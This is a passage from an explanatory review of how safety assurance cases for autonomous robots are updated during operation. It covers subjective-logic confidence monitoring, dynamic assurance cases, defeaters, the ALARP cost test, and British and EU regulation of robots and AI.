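An SPI with a threshold shows only whether the threshold has been crossed. Herd and Heinemann want the assurance case to show how confident engineers can be in each claim, and to update that confidence as the robot operates. They use *subjective logic*, a method of reasoning that distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

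In subjective logic, an *opinion* about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. (It also includes a base rate, the probability people would assign to the claim without any evidence, usually 0.5.) If r observations support the claim and s count against it,

b = r / (r + s + W),

d = s / (r + s + W),

u = W / (r + s + W).

The prior weight W determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty u, and is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. Without any observations, u is 1.

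Herd and Heinemann apply this to software that detects traffic cones, part of a system that helps cars through construction zones. In tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With W = 2, the denominator is 2,334 + 106 + 2 = 2,442, so

b = 2,334 / 2,442 = 0.9558,

d = 106 / 2,442 = 0.0434,

u = 2 / 2,442 = 0.0008.

The belief is almost the same as the share of cones detected, 95.66%. The uncertainty, u, is only 0.0008 because the test included so many cones. It depends only on the number of cones, not on whether they resemble those on real roads, so it would be the same if every test image came from a sunny day. Herd and Heinemann therefore add some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data. They give no rule for how much to add, so that part of the opinion depends on judgement.

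### How a violation changes the opinion

While the car drives, a monitor checks a window of ten camera frames at a time. It counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The formulas above turn the counts for each window into an opinion about the SPI. A window with no violations gives b = 0.83, d = 0 and u = 0.17. A window with two violations gives b = 0.67, d = 0.17 and u = 0.17.

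The monitor uses this opinion to update the opinion about the claim:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI).

Here ω is the opinion about the claim before the window, ω_SPI is the opinion about the SPI, and ω′ is the result. The calculation has two steps:

1. The symbol ⊕ stands for *cumulative fusion*, which has the same effect as adding the new counts to the old ones.
2. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, which turns the opinion that the SPI holds into an opinion that it was violated. The symbol ⊠ then uses that opinion as a *refuting challenger*, which moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief and leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

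Herd and Heinemann describe this penalty as proportional to the belief in a violation. For illustration, suppose the share of belief that the penalty moves equals the belief in a violation. With two violations in ten frames, that share is 2/12, or one-sixth.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| After adding the counts | 0.9551 | 0.0440 | 0.0008 |
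| After the penalty | 0.7959 | 0.2032 | 0.0008 |

A standard Bayesian update would stop at the second row, where two bad frames have little effect beside 2,440 test results. Herd and Heinemann depart from it because they treat a violation as a warning that needs a prompt response, and a window without violations as only weak evidence that all is well. Confidence should therefore fall quickly and recover slowly. In this example, the belief would return to 0.90 after about 2,550 frames without a violation. Fewer would be enough if the engineers had added uncertainty at the start, because new evidence would then carry more weight.

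The disadvantage is that the belief no longer estimates how well the detector works. A belief of 0.80 doesn't mean that the detector finds 80% of cones, and the same windows in a different order can give a different belief. A certifier therefore can't compare the belief with a target such as a maximum number of failures per hour. The belief works better as a warning level, alongside a separate estimate of risk. Herd and Heinemann suggest something similar when they describe their method as complementary to one by Denney and Pai that recalculates operational risk with Bayesian updates.

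### What the simulation showed

Herd and Heinemann tried the method in a driving simulator. In one scenario the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the SPI fell, belief in the claim fell with it, and then both slowly recovered. By the end, the opinion about the claim had less uncertainty and less belief than at the start. In a drive without violations, belief rose. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it provided little evidence.

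The results are curves without final numbers. They show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but not that the level of confidence is right. To test that, researchers would have to check whether belief falls before the car starts making dangerous mistakes, and whether it falls sooner than with a simpler rule.

The monitor also has two weaknesses that the curves would not reveal. It counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an hour on an empty motorway would increase the belief that the detector finds cones. And because a violation requires at least half the cones to be missed, a detector that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never violate the SPI, and belief would rise even though the detector had become about nine times worse than in the tests. Engineers could fix these problems by skipping empty frames and lowering the threshold.

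A harder problem is that the monitor needs the cones' positions, which are available in the simulator but not on a real road. As with the missed snowfalls, engineers would need another sensor or people to label the images afterward. If the labels arrive a week later, the penalty is no longer immediate.

### The cost of assuming independence

The method assumes that successive windows are independent, which is rarely true on a road. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the car spends five seconds approaching a group of cones that hide one another, giving five windows in a row. If each window has two violations, the penalty applies five times and the belief falls from 0.96 to about 0.38, although all the violations come from the same group of cones.

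The assumption can also lead to overconfidence. A thousand frames without a violation give an uncertainty of 2/1,002, or about 0.002. If the frames come from only 20 construction sites and frames from the same site are nearly identical, it would be fairer to count 20 observations. The uncertainty is then 2/22, or about 0.09, about 45 times as high. A certifier who saw the lower figure would think the detector had operated in far more varied conditions than it had.

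Herd and Heinemann plan to model the connection between windows in future work. Until then, engineers could count each construction site once, although evidence would take longer to build up. They could still use individual frames to trigger a fallback, since the car has to respond to hidden cones whether or not a frame counts as new evidence.

### ENTRUST completes the argument during operation

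In the cone example, the claims stay the same and only the confidence in them changes. Updating confidence is not enough for a robot that changes its own settings, because the evidence for the old settings may not apply to the new ones. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called ENTRUST for such systems. Engineers write part of the argument before the robot enters service, and the robot's software completes it during operation. The result is called a *dynamic assurance case*.

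One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that measures properties of the ocean, such as salinity. It can change its speed and switch its sensors on and off. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules. If several settings meet both requirements, it chooses the one with the lowest weighted combination of energy and time. If it can't find suitable settings within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, it must stop.

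Engineers can verify the stopping rule before the mission. Calinescu and colleagues used model checking to show that the controller selects a speed of zero if the 2 seconds run out. Engineers can't verify the measurement and energy requirements beforehand, because whether the robot meets them depends on how fast its sensors work during the mission. The assurance argument therefore has gaps to be filled with evidence from operation.

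A calculation shows how the software can fill the gaps. Suppose the vehicle has one sensor that takes 5 measurements a second, using 3 joules for each, and 90% of the measurements are accurate enough. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 5 seconds and takes 25 measurements. On average, 22.5 of them are accurate enough, and the sensor uses 75 joules, so the vehicle meets both requirements.

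If the sensor slows to 4 measurements a second, the vehicle gets only 18 accurate ones in 10 metres, which is too few. Slowing to 1.6 metres per second lets it take 25 measurements again and meet both requirements, provided the accuracy stays the same. ENTRUST does this kind of check with a probabilistic model of the vehicle and its sensors, and adds the result to the argument as evidence for the new settings. It also stores every version of the argument, so an auditor can find out why the vehicle slowed down.

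This evidence is specific to the settings the vehicle is using, which is an advantage over a case that engineers wrote a year earlier. However, it comes from a model. If silt covers the sensor so that only 50% of the measurements are accurate, but the model still uses 90%, the software would produce a complete argument with a false conclusion. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements are correct and that the rest of the vehicle works properly. They demonstrated ENTRUST on a simulated vehicle and a currency-trading system, so the results don't show how it would perform with a silt-covered sensor.

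### A framework for the whole life of a robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers design, operation and later changes. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one threshold and halts above a higher one.

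Two model-checking tools test the design. One checks the controller's logic, for instance whether it can get stuck. The other calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. A custom program connects the second tool to the assurance case. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the program rechecks them and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still have to link the first tool's results to the assurance case by hand.

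During operation, monitors would check the assumptions behind the claims. If an assumption failed or confidence in a claim fell below a limit such as 0.95, the software would mark the affected claim as reopened. After a change to the robot, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first.

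Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far implemented only the design stage. The monitors and the reopening of claims are still proposals. A claim could be reopened when confidence, calculated with a method like the one for traffic cones, falls below a limit, but that limit would need to be chosen carefully. With a limit of 0.95, a single bad frame would reopen the claim about cones, and it could stay open for thousands of frames.

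### Alarms and explanations as reasons for doubt

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. Engineers often write one as a clause beginning with "unless". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. A defeater for this claim is "unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up".

An earlier study, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), sorted defeaters from published safety arguments into seven categories. Several involve environment change or monitoring. For example, strong wind may drain a drone's battery faster than expected, or interference may stop the battery reading from reaching the ground. The list is a useful prompt for engineers, but it is unlikely to be complete because the study found only six usable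 safety arguments in ten papers.

An alarm can become a defeater, which is a doubt about a claim. Suppose the parcel robot's safety case claims that it stops within half a metre, and a monitor detects wheel slip in one corridor. An engineer adds "unless the floor is wet" to the claim. The doubt remains until someone resolves it, perhaps by repeating the braking trials on a wet floor, lowering the robot's speed limit or keeping it out of that corridor. The engineer may also reject the doubt, for instance if a worn tyre caused the slip, but the worn tyre would then be a separate defeater.

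An unexpected explanation can become a defeater even if no alarm has gone off. Suppose 200 successful stops support the claim that the robot stops for people. If the robot then explains a stop with "Yellow sign ahead", an engineer can add the defeater "unless the robot was stopping for the signs". The 200 stops may then no longer support the claim. The explanation could be wrong, so the engineer should test it before repeating the trials.

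The two kinds of doubt lead to different work. The slip alarm suggests that the claim may be false in a new condition, so the engineers need evidence from that condition. The explanation suggests that the old evidence never supported the claim, even in the original conditions.

Gohar and colleagues propose recording these doubts on a standard form, the defeater card. It includes what raised the doubt, which version of the system was running, where the doubt applies, how engineers dealt with it, what would make them look at it again and, if they dismissed it, why. If one engineer dismisses a slip alarm as the result of a worn tyre and then leaves the company, the next engineer could use the card to check whether anyone ever found a worn tyre.

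Systems for updating assurance cases during operation need someone to specify the triggers in advance. Explanations could help, because a person who reads one that mentions the yellow sign can become suspicious even if nobody wrote a rule about signs.

A lack of defeaters is weak evidence that a claim is true. The 2025 taxonomy lists "arguing from ignorance" as a fallacy, such as calling a battery healthy because it has never had a fault. Similarly, a month without slip alarms supports the claim about braking only if the monitor would have detected a wet floor. Herd and Heinemann describe work by Ratiu and colleagues that addresses this problem with *meta-SPIs*, monitors that detect reasons to doubt the SPIs themselves. For the parcel robot, one could track the number of days since the slip monitor last passed a test on a wet surface.

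### Should software update the case by itself?

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, argue that assurance cases for robots have to change during operation with minimal human intervention. An assurance case refers to many other documents, such as requirements, designs and hazard analyses. When one of them changes, engineers usually have to trace the effects by hand, which is slow and leads to mistakes. The underwater vehicle has no contact with its operator during a mission, so it can't get help from them.

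The amount of data is another reason to automate. If each of 1,000 robots raises one doubt a week and an engineer needs an hour to examine it, the company needs about 25 full-time engineers for this task. Software could at least group the alarms that come from the same wet corridor.

However, software that updates the evidence for a claim can't reliably detect that a claim is missing. Loba and colleagues added the response claim because they thought about what a truck does after it recognises snow, and better data on snowfall would not have revealed that the claim was missing.

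An automatic update can also preserve a mismatch between a claim and its evidence. For the nuclear robot, Abeywickrama and colleagues list a property that they say guarantees that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower mode. But the formula beside it requires only that, at some point in the mission, the robot is in that mode while the radiation is at warning level. A robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second would satisfy the formula. They check the robot's response to radiation separately with their other tool, so the design may well be correct. But a program that copies results into an argument whenever the file is saved would repeat the mismatch each time.

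In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the robot and its environment to help engineers check that safety requirements are complete and consistent. They think some uncertainty will still remain because both the environment and the system are complex. They therefore call for a reflective, iterative approach that makes clear how strong each safety claim is.

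This is a good reason not to treat 0.0008 as the total uncertainty about the cone detector. No amount of data on ordinary cones can show how it handles a kind of barrier that nobody thought to test. Automation can still help, because engineers need data from operation to know which claims to reconsider, but someone also has to ask what the data leave out.

Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest automating updates to low-impact claims and leaving high-stakes ones to people. This depends on sorting the claims correctly. A claim about floor friction may look minor even though every claim about braking depends on it. Calinescu and colleagues also let an operator approve a major change of settings before the robot makes it. They cite UK rules that allowed small unmanned aircraft to adapt some functions by themselves, as long as the operator could see the aircraft.

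It may be better to divide the work by the direction of the change. Software could lower the confidence in a claim and restrict the robot at once, while only a person could restore the confidence or widen the conditions. This would also help meet Loba and colleagues' requirement that a vehicle in service never have an invalid argument. If reviewing a violation takes two weeks, the trucks can meet that requirement only by staying off snowy roads until the review is finished.

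Automatic restrictions can cause problems too. If a faulty monitor stopped a whole fleet at once, the robots could block the streets, as some of Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. But people notice an unnecessary restriction quickly, while an unjustified increase in confidence may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

The same applies to thresholds. Loba and colleagues expect many SPI violations when a system first enters service, and allow engineers to recalibrate the thresholds in response. Raising the limit for missed snowfalls from 5% to 10% would remove the violation in the earlier example, but the trucks would detect no more snow than before. A named person should have to approve that change and record the evidence for it.

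## How do certifiers judge whether a robot is acceptable in its setting?

Two certifiers with the same evidence about a robot could reasonably reach different decisions if it would work in different settings. For example, a hospital might want a small wheeled robot to carry medicines along corridors full of patients and staff, while a nuclear site might want the same robot to measure radiation in a store where nobody works. One certifier could approve the robot and the other refuse it, even if the maker sent both the same file containing the monitor's miss rate, the fallback trials and the tests of the robot's explanations.

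### One miss rate, two settings

The following figures are invented. In both places, the robot encounters 2 relevant environment changes in every 1,000 hours of work, and its monitor misses 5% of them. In the hospital, 1 missed change in 10 leads to harm, for example because the robot fails to stop for a patient on a wet floor. In the store there is nobody to hit, so harm would mean damaging a drum of waste, which follows 1 missed change in 1,000. The rate of harm is

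changes per hour × share missed × chance that a miss causes harm.

| | Calculation | One harmful event every |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 100,000 hours |
| Store | 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.001 | 10 million hours |

The rates differ by a factor of 100, although the robot and the evidence are the same. If the hospital has 20 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, it can expect one harmful event a year. If the store has one robot that works 2,000 hours a year, it can expect one every 5,000 years.

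The chance that a miss causes harm is probably the least certain of the three numbers, because it depends on the building and the people in it, which the maker can't reproduce in a test hall. The final rate is also hard to check by observation. To show with 95% confidence that harmful events are no more frequent than estimated, the robots would have to work without causing one for about three times the estimated average interval between them. For the hospital, that is 300,000 hours, or three years of its fleet's work. The store's robot would need 15,000 years, so its certifier has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what happens when the robot bumps into a drum.

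### What the rate leaves out

The calculation treats all harmful events as equally severe. Suppose the average event in the hospital is a bad fall that costs £20,000 in treatment and compensation, while a damaged drum costs £10 million to clean up. The expected cost is then 20 pence per robot-hour in the hospital and £1 in the store. Once the certifier includes *severity*, the store has the larger risk.

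Aviation limits how often a failure may occur according to its severity. Catastrophic failures typically have to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, according to *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018). The store's rate is 100 times higher than this limit.

*Exposure* determines how risk is spread among people. Suppose half of the hospital's events harm its 500 staff and half harm the 5,000 patients who stay there each year. Each staff member then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmed each year, while a patient's chance is 1 in 10,000 per stay. An average over everyone would understate the risk to staff, who are there all year.

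The *benefit* also differs. In the store, the robot replaces a person who would otherwise receive a dose of radiation. In the hospital, it saves staff some walking, which helps patients only if the staff spend the time on care.

The same *fallback* can be suitable in one place and dangerous in another. A robot that stops in a store can usually wait until the next day, but one that stops in a hospital corridor may block a bed on the way to surgery.

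Finally, the certifier has to consider who bears the risk. The hospital saves money by using the robots, but the robots can hurt patients, who had no say in the decision to use them. This may be unfair even if the average benefit exceeds the average harm.

### When is another safeguard worth its cost?

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and this is the British legal test for whether an operator has done enough. People in the field usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation enforces this duty at nuclear sites, and *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* is its guidance for inspectors. The Act covers all employers in Great Britain, so it also applies to the hospital.

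An operator has to adopt a further safeguard unless the money, time or trouble involved would be *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk. The operator still has to adopt it if these only slightly outweigh the benefit. Suppose a second sensor costs £2,000 a year per robot and reduces the monitor's misses from 5% to 1%, which prevents 80% of the expected harm.

| | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Cost ÷ harm prevented |
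|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 20 robots | £40,000 | £16,000 | 2.5 |
| Store, 1 robot | £2,000 | £1,600 | 1.25 |

No law defines how large the last number must be to count as gross disproportion. ONR cites factors that a former head of the Health and Safety Executive suggested at a public inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. The store's operator expects a harmful event only once in 5,000 years, but the store's ratio is below all of these factors, so the operator should probably fit the sensor. The hospital's ratio is below the factor for workers but above the one for low risks to the public, so two careful certifiers could disagree.

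ONR's inspectors judge ALARP mainly by reasoned argument, with cost calculations as support, so they would not accept this arithmetic by itself. They also ignore whether the operator can afford the safeguard, and they expect the operator to consider any new risks the safeguard creates, such as those from false alarms. If the second sensor made the hospital's robots stop twice as often in front of beds, the table's figure for the benefit would be too high.

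An operator may meet the ALARP duty by doing everything reasonably practicable to reduce a risk and still have an unacceptable risk. ONR judges separately whether society would tolerate the risk in return for the benefits. An operator can also fail the duty when the risk is small, by leaving out a cheap safeguard.

### What six British bodies asked for

Regulators in different fields want much of the same evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on inspection robots held in Manchester on 2 September 2024. Speakers came from the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority.

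The evidence they asked for included:

- explicit assumptions about the robot's abilities and its environment;
- a safety case, started early in the design, that covers fallback modes as well as normal operation;
- simulations and physical tests, first in restricted areas and then more widely;
- proof that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other;
- proof that a human operator can step in when necessary;
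- documents that describe how the robot makes decisions.

The independence requirement addresses common-cause failures. According to the list, the amount of evidence should also match the complexity of the robot's function. The list gives no numbers, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a 5% miss rate is good enough.

Participants emphasised explainability when they discussed the challenges, but the evidence listed for it was documentation. A document can describe how a robot is supposed to decide without showing why it swerved on a particular occasion. The list includes no test of whether explanations are faithful, such as removing the yellow sign from the parcel robot's images.

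The report keeps the answers anonymous, so readers can see differences only between four case studies that participants discussed in groups. The group considering a robot beside a railway was concerned about trespassers, theft and the robot straying onto the working line. The nuclear group wanted to limit safety claims to the robot's autonomous parts and to use hardware to compensate for software errors. It also pointed out that a mapping error could make the robot miss an inspection, which harms nobody at the time but may hide a defect.

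The underwater group wanted evidence that a robot can adapt to different conditions inshore and offshore, and that it doesn't get worse at a repetitive task. Concerns about a firefighting drone included cyberattacks and its decisions in unstructured surroundings.

Two of the shared requests are hard to reconcile. Participants wanted proof that operators can intervene, but they also wanted safety mechanisms for when no human is overseeing the robot. That proof isn't available for an underwater robot with no radio link, so its certifier would have to accept stronger evidence for the safety mechanisms instead. Abeywickrama and colleagues don't report how much stronger that evidence would need to be.

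### Nuclear and aviation rules

The law determines how much of this evidence a certifier can demand. British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. Every nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case that identifies the limits and conditions safety depends on. This duty is binding for as long as the site operates. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also issues guidance on good practice, but it is not binding, and ONR says it is less helpful for novel technology.

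These duties don't mention runtime monitors or decision explanations, so an operator that wants to send a robot into a waste store has to justify its own choice of both. ONR (2024) has aligned its approach to AI with five government principles, one of which is "appropriate transparency and explainability", but the principles are policy and create no duty for a robot to explain each decision.

The balance between cost and safety may shift. The UK government plans to apply nuclear safety standards "proportionately, including in relation to cost", and to merge ONR with the defence nuclear regulator. However, the principles for applying ALARP in the UK government's *Nuclear industry* guidance do not change the legal duties.

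In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules on machine learning. It has consulted on detailed proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are not yet binding. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, so a delivery drone that makes all its own decisions would probably fall outside them. The proposal also leaves reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind some robot policies, for later.

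In a discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including performance monitoring and control over which version of the system is in use. Users and authorities also need information that helps them understand the system's intended function.

The proposal builds on EASA's 283-page *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which includes sections on explainability and on the operational design domain (ODD). But researchers at the German Aerospace Center complain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that developers have no further guidance on how to define the domains on which EASA's method depends. Developers of an office robot face the same problem when they decide how much detail about doors to include in its ODD.

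### Road vehicles, machines and the AI Act

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. The car must detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must carry out a fallback. A recorder stores events such as takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres, each with a time and, where relevant, a broad cause. It doesn't have to store how the software classified an object, so a recorder of this kind would not have revealed the changing classifications before the crash at Tempe.

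In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government will be able to demand information about authorised vehicles and to suspend or withdraw their authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as aviation investigators do. The Act is law, but its main authorisation scheme needs further regulations, and the government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027.

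The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve. When software makes safety-related decisions in such a machine, the manufacturer must enable the machine to record data about those decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Temel's TRACE would keep full records of ordinary decisions for only 24 hours, which might not meet this requirement.

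The Machinery Regulation also comes closest to requiring decision explanations. Where relevant, these machines must communicate to operators, in an understandable way, what they are going to do and why. The regulation doesn't set a test for whether the stated reason is true. Until someone checked, a robot could appear to comply even if it displayed "Stopping for a person" when it was responding to a sign.

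The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Their providers must monitor how they perform after sale, and their users must be able to interpret the output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including many robots. The duties that apply to a particular robot depend on the product law that covers it. For aircraft, they apply through EASA's rules.

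| Rules | Monitoring | Records | Explanation | Binding in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear duties | Operator keeps risks under review | Written safety case | No specific duty | Yes |
| EASA's proposal | Performance in operation | Control of versions | Information for users and authorities | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Car recognises its limits | Timed events with broad causes | No account of each decision | Yes, for cars approved under it |
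| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Checks on authorised vehicles | Information for government and inspectors | No specific duty | Partly |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervision of autonomous mobile machines | Safety decisions for one year | Planned actions and reasons | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Provider monitors after sale | Logs for at least six months | Output that users can interpret | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

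The rules in the table give certifiers firmer grounds for demanding monitoring and records than for demanding explanations. Even where a rule requires reasons, a certifier who wants evidence that those reasons reflect how the robot made its decision will usually have to ask for it as part of the assurance case.

### Restrict, review or certify again

An approval covers a particular robot in particular conditions. If either changes, the operator can *restrict* the robot's use, *review* whether the old evidence still applies, or apply for *renewed certification*, in which the certifier judges the robot again.

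If a lamp fails, the parcel robot needs a restriction, such as a lower speed until somebody replaces the lamp. If the floor is slowly wearing smooth, a review is needed because the braking trials will eventually stop applying. If the robot moves from the nuclear store to the hospital, it should be certified again even if its parts are unchanged, because the rate of harm in the earlier example becomes 100 times higher.

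Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2018 that robots should help judge whether they are acceptable in their setting, an idea they call *self-certification*. A certifier approves the robot within certain bounds, and the robot then checks whether it is still within them. To do this, it needs a *safety model*, which contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case, and a *self model*, which describes the robot's parts and how they should behave.

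Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to the ground at least once a second. The process works as follows:

1. A health check detects damage to the radio antenna and updates the self model.
2. A monitor compares this with the safety model and concludes that the aircraft can no longer meet the reporting rule.
3. The aircraft's decision-making program checks how serious this is. The antenna may have lost only its ability to receive, in which case the aircraft can still report and may continue.
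4. If the aircraft can't report and has no other way to fly safely, it makes an emergency landing.

The advantage is that the robot doesn't have to stop for every change. A human reviewer might need a week to establish that a half-broken antenna still satisfies the rule. But Fisher and colleagues expected engineers to write the monitors by hand, because safety cases are long and informal. The robot can't check any assumption the engineers leave out.

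Fisher and colleagues proposed this architecture but left building and deploying such systems to future work. They also noted that it was unclear what a "certified" autonomous system is. A certifier would have to decide in advance which kinds of change the robot may judge by itself. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't require a new assessment if the provider described the change in advance and included it in the original assessment.

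### Which changes count?

Makers can't repeat every test after every change. If a full set of trials takes two months and the software changes every month, each version will be replaced before its trials finish. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trial assessments of AI for nuclear sites, says not every change needs complete revalidation. It recommends a proportionate method for working out whether a change affects the system's inputs, its behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it.

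By contrast, the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that nobody can presume that evidence for one robot body, set of tasks or configuration is still valid after a "material change". The two positions are compatible, but this one requires an engineer who wants to skip a test to show that the change doesn't matter. That seems the safer rule for learned policies, where a small update can alter behaviour in unintended ways.

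EU product law concentrates on changes to the product. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who modifies a machine in a way its maker didn't plan takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a hazard that needs new protection. A hospital that fitted faster motors to its robots could take on these duties. But switching to a different floor polish doesn't modify the robot, even though the polish may double the robot's stopping distance.

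The ALARP duty handles this case better because it applies to the risk, whatever causes it. ONR notes that changed circumstances can alter both the risk and the adequacy of the controls. It also doesn't generally accept that an increase in risk is justified merely because it is short. So a hospital couldn't defend a week of full-speed driving on the new polish by saying the trials would end by Friday. It would have to slow the robots down or show that doing so was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

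### Who is responsible after a change?

Suppose a robot slides on new floor polish in a hospital and hits a visitor. The cleaning contractor chose the polish, the hospital didn't tell the robot's maker, and the maker's monitor didn't detect the slip. The contractor, the hospital and the maker could each say someone else should have noticed the problem.

The RAILS project studied responsibility in situations like this from January 2022 to June 2024. The University of Oxford's *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes a team from Oxford, York, Leeds and University College London that covered driverless vehicles and drones. The project asked how responsibility is affected when the environment keeps changing and when the robot keeps learning. The Oxford Robotics Institute lists Sense-Assess-eXplain, which planned the vehicle that would explain its response to rain,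 as related work.

In June 2022, the team held a workshop with companies and lawyers. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI* reports that designers expect machines to fail sometimes, but the public may expect them to be infallible. It compares this expectation with the Post Office scandal, in which British courts tried hundreds of sub-postmasters on the assumption that the accounting software couldn't be wrong. Robot records can be wrong too, so an investigator who treats a log entry such as "path clear" as fact could blame a visitor when the camera was at fault.

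Workshop participants also discussed cost, since a car may become too expensive for the disabled and elderly people it was supposed to help if the public insists that it be near-perfect. They thought the public could accept some failures if people trusted the system behind the product, as they do in aviation, where companies admit errors and staff can report mistakes without blame. That is plausible, but the participants had an interest in the technology, and passengers might see it differently.

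RAILS planned an assurance case for robots that learn in service, a tool for identifying who or what caused an event, and a form of governance that adapts as the robot changes. In the case of the visitor's accident, this governance would have to specify in advance who must report a change of floor polish and to whom.

ONR's position is that operators of nuclear sites may pass some of the work to suppliers but remain legally accountable. ONR therefore expects contracts to provide for updates that the operator can trace. This gives the certifier one organisation to question, but it also puts pressure on operators to understand technology they didn't build, and suppliers may be reluctant to reveal how it works.

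### What assessors find hard

In the trial assessments in the ONR report, regulators and nuclear companies met between September 2025 and March 2026 to discuss two uses of AI: reading X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste. Neither involved a mobile robot, and the models didn't learn in service, so these were easier cases than the hospital robot.

The participants used a mock assurance case with claims that the requirements are defined well enough, that the system meets them at first, and that it will continue to meet them. They found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR says that this finding is not a formal position and depends on the detailed designs. The project aimed to speed up the use of AI, so its conclusion is better evidence that approval is possible than that it will be easy.

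The first claim is hard to assess when engineers haven't fully defined what the system should do, because the assessor has nothing to compare a failure with. AI can also fail in less predictable ways than ordinary software. Assessors want to compare the AI with the alternative, such as a human inspector, but there is often little data from real use. For welds, even training data is scarce, because good manufacturing produces few defects.

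Certifiers are also limited by skills, because an assessor needs to understand both machine learning and the work it supports. ONR says the nuclear sector has limited specialist knowledge for buying such systems wisely. A research review it commissioned found no suitable way yet to assure AI by itself where a failure would have serious consequences, but concluded that AI can work in many nuclear uses when engineers combine it with other technology. For the robot in the store, that could be a simple bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels before the robot can damage a drum. The certifier could then approve the robot without first having to trust its vision software.

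No such switch can handle everything in the hospital. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects that the Assuring Autonomy International Programme supported. Only one, on AI for ambulance calls, used a method to study the whole work setting, including the staff, their tasks and the organisation around them. The reviewers are from the university that ran the programme, so they had little reason to exaggerate this gap.

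They warn that AI can perform worse in practice than in tests, and that people miss hazards when nobody is clearly responsible for checking on the technology. New technology can also change how people work. For example, nurses who rely on the hospital's robots might start leaving trolleys in the corridor because the robots drive around them. That would push the robots closer to patients, and the chance that a missed change causes harm might rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. The rate of harm would then double even though the monitor's miss rate stayed at 5%, so the certifier needs somebody to keep watching the corridor as well as the robot.
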